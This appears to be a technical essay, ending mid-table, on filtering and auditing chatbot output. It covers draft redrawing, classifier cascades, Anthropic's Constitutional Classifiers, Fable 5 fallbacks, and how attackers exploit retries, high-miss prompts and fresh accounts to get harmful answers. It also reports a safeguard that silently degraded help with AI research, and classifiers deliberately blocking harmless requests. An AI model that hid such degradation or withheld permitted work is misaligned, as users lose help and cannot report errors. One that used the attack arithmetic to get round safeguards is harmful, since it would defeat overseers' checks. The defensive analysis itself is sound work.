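Parallel drafting can also change the released failure rate F. If the pipeline numbers the drafts in advance and releases the lowest-numbered one that passes, F stays at bβ/A. If it releases whichever accepted draft finishes first, it favors shorter drafts. This would lower F on a prompt where the safe drafts are short refusals and the unsafe ones are long instructions, but raise it where the unsafe drafts are shorter.

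### Streaming

Most chat services stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. This conflicts with redrawing, because rejecting a draft is too late once the user has read it. The pipeline therefore has to hide the whole draft until the judge has finished, so the user waits nine seconds for the first words instead of seeing them almost immediately.

A classifier that checks the answer as it is generated is only a partial solution, because it can stop the answer partway but cannot take back text already sent. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens next when a developer has set up a second model to take over. If the request is streaming, the text already sent stays and the second model continues from it. Otherwise, the system discards the partial text and the second model answers from the beginning.

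Only the second of these outcomes resembles a fresh draft. A continuation depends on the text written before the stop, so the formulas for independent drafts do not apply to it. If the classifier stops the first model before it has written anything, there is no text to withdraw, but the user's wait for the first words includes the time spent on the failed attempt.

Checking an answer as it is written also gives the classifier many chances to wrongly reject it. If the classifier checked each answer 50 times, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would stop 4.9% of harmless answers. The true figure would be lower because real checks overlap heavily. Even so, classifiers for streamed text usually need some smoothing so that one odd word does not stop an answer.

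### Cascades

Judging a draft can cost more than writing it. In Watts and Sokol's secret-key experiment, a single check cost 1.41 times as much as a draft. A cascade reduces this cost by having a cheap judge read every draft and pass only the suspicious ones to an expensive judge. The cascade rejects a draft only if both judges object.

Suppose the cheap judge flags a share α₁ of safe drafts and misses a share β₁ of unsafe ones. Among the drafts it flags, the expensive judge rejects a share α₂ of the safe ones and misses a share β₂ of the unsafe ones. The share of drafts that reach the expensive judge is

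e = b(1 − β₁) + (1 − b)α₁

and the average judging cost per draft is j₁ + e·j₂, where j₁ and j₂ are the costs of one check by each judge. A safe draft is rejected only if both judges get it wrong, so the combined false rejection rate is

α = α₁α₂

An unsafe draft gets through if the cheap judge misses it, or if the cheap judge flags it and the expensive judge misses it:

β = β₁ + (1 − β₁)β₂

If the high-compute judge checks only the drafts that the low-compute judge flags, the combined miss rate cannot be lower than the low-compute judge's, however good the high-compute judge is. The low-compute judge therefore needs a threshold that passes very few harmful drafts, even if it flags many safe ones.

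Suppose the expensive judge is the one from the worked example, and the cheap judge costs 5% as much, flags 20% of safe drafts and misses 2% of unsafe ones. The last column uses a stricter threshold for the expensive judge, with a false rejection rate of 50% and a miss rate of 0.2%, as in the earlier bell-curve model.

| | Expensive judge alone | Cascade | Cascade, stricter expensive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
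| False rejection rate, α | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Miss rate, β | 5% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Judging cost, ordinary prompt | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Judging cost, hard prompt | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| F, ordinary prompt | 0.29% | 0.37% | 0.13% |
| F, hard prompt | 33% | 39% | 18% |

At an unchanged threshold, the cascade is cheaper but slightly less safe than the expensive judge alone. But its combined false rejection rate is so low that the operator can make the expensive judge much stricter, and the cascade is then both cheaper and safer. It saves almost nothing on hard prompts, because the cheap judge flags nearly everything.

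These figures assume that the second judge has the same error rates on flagged drafts as on all drafts. That is probably too optimistic for α₂, since the second judge will often wrongly flag the same safe drafts as the first. An operator should measure α₂ and β₂ on flagged drafts.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues give the most detailed public account of a cascade built for a commercial assistant. Anthropic's earlier safeguard used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read only the answer. The team first replaced both with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. The exchange classifier was more robust but used 50% more computation.

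The next version was a cascade of two exchange classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the second classifier's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal test sets. This follows the formulas, since the first threshold keeps β₁ low and the second limits how many harmless users the system refuses.

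About 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. By the cost formula, judging should then cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The smaller classifier would account for 77% of that cost, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The new system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Replacing the large classifier with a newer one cut the cost threefold by itself, so the cascade was not the main reason for the saving.

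The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the generator computes internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation. On one open model, it would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. To avoid false alarms from single words, the probe averages its scores over recent tokens. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score was a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the large classifier's (45%).

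The probe and the large classifier work well together because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the large classifier's than the small classifier's did, and a weighted average of the probe's and large classifier's scores performed better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, although equal weights did nearly as well. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

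The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
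| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system reduces computation 40-fold relative to the exchange classifier, the most computationally demanding of the four, and about 29-fold relative to the earlier pair. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% for a service running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of classifiers.

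The compute saving is well established, but the evidence on robustness is thinner. At the earlier pair's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they found one. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favorable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and bounties changed between rounds. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and in about 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a universal attack, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty program found universal attacks on the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

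The number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries is based on every query the testers sent, including attempts that produced nothing harmful, so it is not a miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues also note a possible bias in their tests on recorded attacks. They counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, although some harmful text might have reached the user before then.

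The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. It is only about a third lower than the rate for the earlier pair in the table, and the two versions in between refused even less.

The system stops answers without drawing new ones. With so few refusals, redrawing could help at most one request in 2,000. It might not help even then, because the classifier reads the prompt as well as the answer and could reject every new draft if the prompt looks suspicious.

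### What the user gets instead

When no draft passes, the choice of fallback can matter more than the cap on drafts. On the hard prompt with a cap of three, 64.7% of requests reach the fallback. The table shows the share of all hard requests that then end in an unsafe answer.

| Fallback | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Refusal or harmless fixed reply | 11.8% |
| Another model (20% of drafts unsafe), checked by the same judge | 12.4% |
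| The same model, unchecked | 24.7% |
| Best rejected draft, if the ranking is perfect | 74% |
| Random rejected draft | 76% |
| No filter at all | 90% |

Releasing the best of the rejected drafts defeats the filter on this prompt, because nearly 99% of the drafts that the judge rejects are unsafe and there is usually no safe one to choose. On the ordinary prompt, only a third of the rejected drafts are unsafe, so releasing one does much less damage. Releasing a random rejected draft would raise unsafe answers from 0.29% to about 0.39% of requests, and releasing the best one under a perfect ranking would raise them only to about 0.30%.

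A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is the simplest safe option. A carefully reviewed fixed reply can be more useful at no extra risk. The parent who asked about painkillers would be better served by the number of a poison helpline and advice to follow the label or ask a pharmacist, even though this wouldn't answer the question.

When every draft is rejected, a person can give a real answer, but only if few requests need it. If a system receives 100,000 requests a day, 1% of them hard, and is limited to three drafts per request, about 930 requests will need a person. At five minutes each, answering them would take 78 hours a day, or about ten full-time staff. With only one draft per request, nearly 15,000 requests would need a person.

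Another model can help if it is less likely to write something unsafe, or if its unsafe answers would do less damage. Its answers need checking too, as the table shows. If the judge also rejects the second model's answer, the pipeline still needs a refusal or a fixed reply to return.

### Attempt caps and rejection budgets

*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a pipeline can release rejected text by design. Its method, Self-Step Rejection, is meant to improve mathematical reasoning rather than safety. A model writes a solution in steps of up to 2,048 tokens, and a small add-on to the same model accepts or rejects each step. After a rejection, the model rewrites only that step.

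The method allows the model at most eight attempts at each step. If the judge rejects all eight, the system keeps the one that scored highest. The method also allows at most 12 rejections across a whole solution, after which the system accepts every remaining step without scoring it.

These rules make sense for mathematics, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer and stopping would guarantee no answer. In a safety layer, the same budget would switch the filter off for the prompts that had triggered it most often. An operator could keep both limits but have the system refuse when either runs out. A budget for a whole conversation might also catch a user whose requests each pass on the third draft, which a cap on individual requests would not.

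With Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, the system used up its rejection budget on 3.0% of problems and reached the attempt cap on 0.4% of steps. The judge rejected 21% of attempts overall. If every attempt had independently carried the same 21% chance of rejection, eight rejections in a row would have occurred on about four steps in a million, rather than the observed 4,000. The rejections cluster where the generator performs poorly, as they do with hard prompts.

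Redoing one step takes much less time than starting again. On contest problems, redoing single steps raised accuracy from 54.5% to 64.6%, while using 1.21 times as many tokens and lengthening the full run from 1.09 to 1.26 hours. Writing eight complete solutions and taking the most common answer reached 62.4% in 8.81 hours. Making the judge stricter, by raising the target rejection rate from 17.8% to 30%, increased the tokens to 1.37 times the original but left accuracy almost unchanged.

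### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used another model as the fallback on a large scale when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than a refusal. It had made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner. It reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

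Fallback rates varied widely around that average, depending on the kind of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that they differed between benchmarks and reached 100% on one called ProgramBench. A user whose work resembled that benchmark was effectively using Opus 4.8.

For requests about developing frontier language models, one safeguard initially limited the model's effectiveness without telling the user. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes a huge outcry, after which Anthropic apologized and made these requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category. When a fallback is hidden, users who cannot tell a false rejection from a poor answer cannot report it, and the operator loses one way to find out where α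 is too high.

False rejections remained the main complaint. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A new classifier, added after a report of a way around the safeguards, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. When the model returned in July after a suspension under US export controls, many users thought it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, says the model was unchanged and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

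Later updates reduced the problem. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. For Fable 5.1, released in September, it reported 60% fewer false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's guide for AWS customers, *Claude Fable 5.1*, still warns of refusal rates "materially higher than on previous Claude models" and tells developers to treat a refusal as a primary response path.

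Fable 5.1 also provides a rare measurement of how much a fallback reduces quality. On 66 difficult technical tasks, it scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, though paddo points out that none of the tasks was about cybersecurity. The standard error was about two points for each score, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

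The fallback can also be the weaker point for safety. Paddo reports from the system card for Fable 5.1 that in one Anthropic test with a strong simulated attacker, 64% of requests went to a fallback model. Every successful attack came through a fallback answer, and none of the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself failed. This comparison is somewhat biased against the fallback models, because they received the most suspicious requests. In a separate test of computer use, 8 of the 29 successful attacks did not involve a fallback. Still, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

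Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about biology, chemistry and frontier model development now go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. After a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back. If users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message and try Fable again.

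### Retrying on a chain of models

Developers building products on Anthropic's models can list up to three fallback models for the system to try in order. This resembles redrawing after a rejection, except that every attempt must use a different model. To draw again from the model that a classifier has just stopped, a developer would have to write the retry loop in the product's own code.

Switching to another model after a rejection can work much better than redrawing from the same one, but only if the later models are safer on that prompt. Suppose 90% of the first model's drafts for a hard prompt are unsafe, 50% of the second's and 20% of the third's, and the judge is the one from the worked example. Trying one draft from each model in turn answers 88% of requests and gives an unsafe answer to 7.1% of all requests. Trying three drafts from the first model answers only 35% and gives an unsafe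 answer to 11.8% of all requests.

Switching models adds its own costs. Providers store a processed version of the conversation so that they don't have to process it again for each new message, but each model needs its own copy, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. Anthropic refunds the extra charge in most cases. It also bills for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, but only in categories where it measures few false positives, such as biology.

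For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic sends further requests in the same conversation directly to the model that answered. This is sensible because it avoids another attempt that the classifier would probably stop, but after a false rejection it leaves the user with the weaker model for longer.

The chain also needs spare capacity. If a fallback model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the user gets the earlier refusal, so a developer has to plan for the peak number of refusals as well as the average.

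## Users who try to get harmful output released

An average failure rate weights each prompt by how often people send it. A user who wants a harmful answer sends only the prompts most likely to produce one, and can send them repeatedly. With a cap of ten drafts, 0.54% of requests end in an unsafe release when 1% of traffic is hard prompts, compared with 25.5% for a user who sends only hard prompts.

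Hostile users can also look for prompts on which both the unsafe rate b and the miss rate β are high. Suppose that for one rare kind of prompt, 90% of drafts are unsafe and the judge misses 30% of those instead of 5%. With a cap of ten drafts, a single request then has a 74% chance of producing an unsafe answer. If one request in 100,000 is of this kind, such requests add less than 0.001 percentage points to the average rate of unsafe answers, so tests on ordinary traffic would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

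### Repeated requests

If each request independently has probability r of ending in an unsafe release, the chance of at least one unsafe release in q requests is

1 − (1 − r)^q

because (1 − r)^q is the chance that all q requests end some other way. An even chance takes about 0.69/r requests when r is small.

| Prompt and draft cap | Unsafe release per request, r | At least one in 10 requests | Requests for an even chance |
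|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ten drafts | 0.29% | 2.9% | about 237 |
| Hard, one draft | 4.5% | 37% | about 15 |
| Hard, three drafts | 11.8% | 71% | 6 |
| Hard, ten drafts | 25.5% | 95% | 3 |

The formula also works for all hostile users together. If r is one in 10,000 and they send a total of 10,000 requests a day, the chance that at least one of them gets an unsafe answer is 63% each day.

Independence across attempts is a strong assumption. A judge with an average miss rate of 5% might miss 10% of unsafe drafts on half of the hard prompts and none on the other half. Repeating a prompt from the second half would never work, so someone who repeats a single hard prompt succeeds at most half the time. That limit doesn't apply to someone who tries several prompts.

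### Free attempts and wasted drafts

On the hard prompt, each draft has a 4.5% chance (bβ) of being unsafe and getting released, so an attacker needs about 22 drafts on average, or 1/(bβ), whatever the cap. A higher cap means the attacker sends fewer requests, because the operator's system redraws after each rejection. The average is 22 requests with a cap of one draft per request, 8.5 with a cap of three, and 3.9 with a cap of ten.

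Under a rating scale that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, a jailbreak scores low for ease of use if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second try. A pipeline that retries automatically could make a known jailbreak more serious by moving it from the low end of that scale toward the high end.

Someone who only wants to waste the operator's money needs a different kind of prompt, one for which the judge rejects every draft. Such a request uses all the drafts the cap allows, and without a cap it would never finish. If writing and judging a draft costs 4 cents, the request costs 40 cents with a cap of ten, compared with less than 5 cents for an ordinary request. If 10% of requests are like this, they use 22% of all drafts with a cap of three and 49% with a cap of ten.

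The fallback may be an even easier target. If a person spends five minutes answering each request the pipeline cannot, 1,000 such requests take up about 83 hours of staff time. A novelist whose harmless questions about poisons keep failing an overcautious judge can use just as much staff time, so heavy use of the fallback does not prove hostility.

### Stopping after a confident rejection

An operator can keep most of the benefit of redrawing by redrawing borderline drafts but refusing to redraw when the judge is confident that a draft is unsafe. The pipeline could go straight to the fallback whenever a draft exceeds a second, higher harm-score threshold. In the bell-curve model, one such threshold catches 73% of unsafe drafts and only 1% of safe ones.

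| Rule | Ordinary requests sent to the fallback | Unsafe releases per hard request | Average drafts per hard request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 14% | 4.5% | 1 |
| Up to three | 0.3% | 11.8% | 2.6 |
| Up to ten | almost none | 25.5% | 5.7 |
| Up to ten, stopping after a confident rejection | 5.1% | 5.7% | 1.3 |

The stopping rule removes nearly all of the extra attempts that redraws give an attacker, and most of the wasted drafts. It also leaves 5.1% of honest users' requests unanswered. In about four-fifths of those cases the rejected draft was unsafe, but the user had asked an innocent question and a redraw would probably have produced a good answer. The rule still allows redraws after low-confidence rejections, so an attacker who can get drafts rejected that way keeps the extra attempts.

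### Counting rejections

An operator can also count rejections per account. It should count rejected drafts rather than failed requests, because redraws then use up the attacker's allowance. Suppose the operator suspends an account for the rest of the day after M rejected drafts. The chance that an attacker who sends only hard prompts gets an unsafe answer first is

1 − (0.865/0.910)^M

where 0.865 is the chance that the judge rejects a draft, and 0.910 is the chance that it either rejects a draft or accepts an unsafe one. The draft cap does not appear in the formula. The table compares this attacker with an honest user who sends 30 ordinary requests a day.

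| Rejected drafts before suspension, M | Attacker gets an unsafe answer first | Honest user suspended on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.3% |
| 15 | 53% | 0.08% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0005% |

None of these limits works well. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of safe drafts is too inaccurate to be used for suspending accounts, even though redrawing makes it tolerable for individual answers. With a false rejection rate of 0.05%, about the share of traffic flagged in the production trial by Cunningham and colleagues, the operator could suspend accounts after three rejections. That would wrongly suspend about one honest user in two million per day and limit the attacker's chance of success to 14%, assuming one draft per request and the same 5% miss rate.

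In practice, however, false rejections cluster because people ask about the same subject repeatedly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a student revising for a biology exam could have used up an allowance of three rejections in minutes. An operator should exclude rejections in such deliberately overcautious categories from the count, or give them much less weight.

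### Hidden scores, rate limits and human review

Hiding the judge's scores does not change r for any prompt, but it makes high-r prompts harder to find. Someone who sees only the outcomes would need roughly 2,300 requests per prompt to reliably tell a 1% success rate from a 2% one, whereas scores could reveal the difference much sooner. A slow answer still suggests that drafts were rejected, unless the pipeline always writes its drafts in parallel. Without the scores, honest users lose an explanation of what went wrong, so the operator should still tell them when a safeguard has intervened, for the reasons raised by Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

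Rate limits put a ceiling on q. If r is one in 10,000, an even chance of success takes about 6,900 requests, or 139 days at a limit of 50 a day. The same limit does nothing against a hard prompt with a cap of ten drafts, where three requests are enough. Rate limits are more reliable against wasted spending. At 50 requests a day, one account can cost the operator at most $20 a day with a cap of ten drafts, or $6 with a cap of three. The limits inconvenience heavy users, especially developers whose software sends thousands of requests, and the operator will probably have to exempt them.

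Human reviewers can look at a suspicious account's whole history before anyone suspends it. If 100 of 100,000 accounts are hostile, setting M = 15 sends reviewers about 76 honest accounts and up to 100 hostile ones each day, which takes up to 29 hours of work at ten minutes per account. Setting M = 10 sends them nearly 4,300 honest accounts a day and raises the work to more than 700 hours. Honest users also lose privacy, because a stranger reads their conversations, and they lose time if their accounts stay frozen until the review is over.

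Developers can also give verified users a more permissive judge. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocks routine but high-risk professional security work, such as testing whether a client's network can be broken into, until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the version with fewer safeguards. This moves much of the burden of false rejections from the conversation to the application process. Honest people who do not belong to a recognized organization may find it harder to get an application approved than to get a legitimate response past the judge.

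### Inspection games

Acceptance sampling usually treats the defect rate as a property of the factory, but in another branch of the theory, someone chooses it. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector checks whether another party, the inspectee, obeys the rules. The inspector mainly wants to deter violations but, if one happens, wants the best possible chance of detecting it, as early as possible.

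Suppose a supplier gains g = 1 by passing off a bad lot and pays a penalty of P = 9 if caught. The customer inspects each lot with probability p, and an inspection misses 5% of bad lots. Cheating does not pay if p is at least

g / [(1 − β)(g + P)] = 1 / (0.95 × 10) = 10.5%

The customer has to choose at random which lots to inspect, because a supplier that knows every ninth lot will be inspected can cheat on the other eight. If the customer inspects every lot, the supplier stops cheating, the inspections find nothing, and the customer is tempted to drop them.

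The customer can also reduce its losses by moving first. Suppose an inspection costs the customer 1 and an undetected bad lot costs it 20. If both sides choose at the same time, the supplier cheats on 5.3% of lots, just often enough to make inspections worth their cost, and the customer loses an average of 1.05 per lot. If the customer instead announces an inspection rate slightly above 10.5% and keeps to it, the supplier's best choice is never to cheat, and the customer's average loss falls to about 0.11. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use the term "leadership" for an inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it.

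*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends leadership to inspections that can raise false alarms. In the example, if inspections wrongly condemn 10% of good lots, the customer has to inspect 11.6% of lots instead of 10.5%, because an honest supplier can now be penalized too. An honest supplier then loses an average of 0.10 per lot to undeserved penalties, a tenth of what cheating would bring in.

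Other papers model the same conflict in quality contracts. In *Acceptance sampling in a producer—supplier conflicting environment* (Tapiero, 1995), both sides choose how to sample the same lot, and the payoffs depend on the producer's and consumer's risks. In *Contract design and the control of quality in a conflictual environment* (Reyniers and Tapiero, 1995), the supplier chooses how much effort to put into quality and the buyer decides whether to inspect. The paper studies the effect of penalties for defective units. A companion paper, *The delivery and control of quality in supplier-producer contracts* (1995), studies the effects of price rebates and warranty claim costs.

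A sampling plan can discourage poor quality. Under the 134-item plan described earlier, if a supplier lets defects rise from 1% to 2%, the acceptance rate falls from 96.6% to about 73%. If an accepted lot earns 100 and a rejected one earns nothing, the supplier loses about 24 per lot on average, so lowering quality is profitable only if it saves more than that. *The Effect of Acceptance Sampling and Risk Aversion on the Quality Delivered* (1994) finds that suppliers who dislike risk deliver higher quality.

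A user whose draft fails the judge usually loses nothing. With no penalty (P = 0), the formula requires an inspection rate of 1/0.95, or 105%, which is impossible, so rejection alone can't deter anyone even if the judge reads every draft. Deterrence needs a separate penalty, usually the loss of the account. An account that the operator permanently closes after ten rejected drafts yields an average of 0.52 unsafe answers to hard prompts, so replacing it has to cost the attacker more than about half of what one unsafe answer is worth. Random selection is still useful for deciding which accounts get an expensive human review, because attackers can't then learn how to avoid being selected.

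### Anonymous users

Most of these models assume that the inspector can identify and punish the inspectee. This holds for a supplier, which is known by name and could lose its contract and future orders, but an anonymous user can open a new account, which brings P back to almost zero. With a limit of ten rejected drafts, a second account raises the attacker's chance of an unsafe answer from 40% to 64%. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies defences that analyze a user's past requests and answers together, which can catch patterns that no single request reveals. These defences also depend on a stable account or other identifier.

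Leadership, or committing to a policy first, may also work against the operator. A supplier who knows the inspection rate still does not know which lots the customer will open, but anonymous users can keep testing the same deployed judge and share what they learn. Some attackers also value a harmful answer so highly that no penalty the operator can impose would stop them.

Even then, safeguards can make an attack take too long. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure safeguards by how much they delay an attacker. Their hypothetical developer suspends accounts that keep making suspicious requests, then warns and bans their owners, and checks identities so that banned users can't easily return. People review the worst cases and may report them to the authorities. The developer also patches newly discovered weaknesses every 24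 hours, so attackers can't rely on a prompt with a high r for long.

To test all this, Clymer and colleagues would have the system tell testers when it would have banned them and add a time penalty to their score, since real bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. A separate team would set the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. Suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers, an attacker can use ten a day, and getting past the safeguards adds a quarter of a day per answer. The project then takes 35 days instead of ten, and anyone unwilling to spend more than a month on it gives up. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is hard to make when a few answers can do serious harm. In that case, r itself has to be very small.

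### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the best early evidence about a deployed filter under attack comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers guarded a Claude model with an early version of the separate prompt and answer classifiers that Anthropic later replaced. They trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They then looked for the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. One limit was half a percentage point of extra false alarms on longer conversations from a public collection.

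Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. That increase was not statistically significant, though the classifiers affected harmless chemistry questions more.

If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 15 attempts for an even chance of succeeding, compared with one before. Someone retrying a single failed attack would probably need more, because 4.4% is an average over many different attacks and one that has already failed is likely to be weaker than average. The estimate also uses a low bar for success, since serious misuse may require detailed answers to a series of questions.

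The tests with people were harder to pass. In a two-month program with bounties of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get an earlier prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. None found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to deploy it. The number of successful reports also ranged from four for the most resistant question to more than 30 for the least. An attacker who needs only one answer can target the least resistant question, so the most resistant one matters mainly to an attacker who needs all ten.

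In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each step of a ten-step process has a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to all ten. The 60% comes from their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions over all attempts. The model treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, so the result is only a rough guide.

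They also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from the classifiers rather than the model's own training, at least on prompts that people had written to get past classifiers.

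A week-long public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test of a more practical version. About 339 experienced participants held more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did by the end, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It notes that in a live service it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and fix any weakness they reveal.

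### Later results

Government testers have since found that strong safeguards take much longer to defeat but can still fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For biological misuse, finding one took about 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. Protection varied greatly between companies and between kinds of harmful request, so a good result in biology is weak evidence of protection in other subjects.

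Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after the reported bypass. Even if it stopped only 99% of attempts, a user would need 69 independent attempts for an even chance of getting through. Anthropic says that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. At the end of June 2026, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

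Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category. Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. The lack of a known severe jailbreak is more reassuring the harder people have looked for one, so the expert time spent searching is more useful for comparing systems than whether a jailbreak has been found.

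## Checking released output with sampling plans

An audit of released answers measures what users received, whichever part of the pipeline let it through. Reviewers read a random sample from each lot, and the lot passes if they find no more unsafe answers than the plan allows. A factory can send a bad lot back, but users have already read these answers, so the operator has to respond to a failed audit by changing the system, for example by returning to an earlier model, making the threshold stricter or lowering the draft cap.

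### Defining the lot

As in a factory, everything in a lot should come from the same process. For a chatbot, a lot could be one product's answers for one day, with the same generator, judge, threshold and draft cap throughout. If the operator replaces the judge at noon, the afternoon's answers are a new lot. Answers from a fallback model also belong in the lot, since users receive them.

A lot that combines many prompt types can hide a high rate of unsafe answers in one of them, and so can an overall risk target. An operator could treat each prompt type as a separate lot, but the required sample barely shrinks until the lot is small, so 20 prompt types take nearly 20 times as much reading as one combined lot. Even if a lot has only 1,000 answers and three are unsafe, reviewers have to read 631 to have a 95% chance of finding an unsafe one. A reasonable compromise is a daily lot for the whole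 product, plus monthly lots for the few prompt types that could do the most harm.

### Zero failures or a small allowance

The simplest plan passes a lot only if the sample contains no unsafe answers. If a share p of a large lot is unsafe, a random sample of n answers contains none with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to the consumer's risk, which is the chance of passing a lot that bad, gives

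n = ln(consumer's risk) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of rejecting a batch in which 0.3% of answers are unsafe, reviewers have to read 998 answers, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, they have to read about 300,000 answers, which takes 10,000 hours and is impractical to do every day.

The pipeline in the worked example would pass the 998-answer audit less than 2% of the time, because with a cap of three drafts and 1% hard prompts, about 0.41% of its released answers are unsafe. But the plan also fails good systems. If only 0.05% of a system's released answers are unsafe, which is one-sixth of the limit, a sample of 998 still contains at least one unsafe answer 39% of the time. With daily audits, this producer's risk means about 12 failures a month.

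Reading more answers and allowing a few failures makes a good system less likely to be rejected. If the plan allows two unsafe answers in about 2,100, the consumer's risk at an unsafe rate of 0.3% is still 5%, but the producer's risk at 0.05% falls to 9%. Allowing three in about 2,600 cuts the producer's risk to 4%. The table gives the operating characteristic curves of the first two plans.

| True share of unsafe answers | Passes with 0 allowed in 998 | Passes with 2 allowed in 2,100 |
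|---|---|---|
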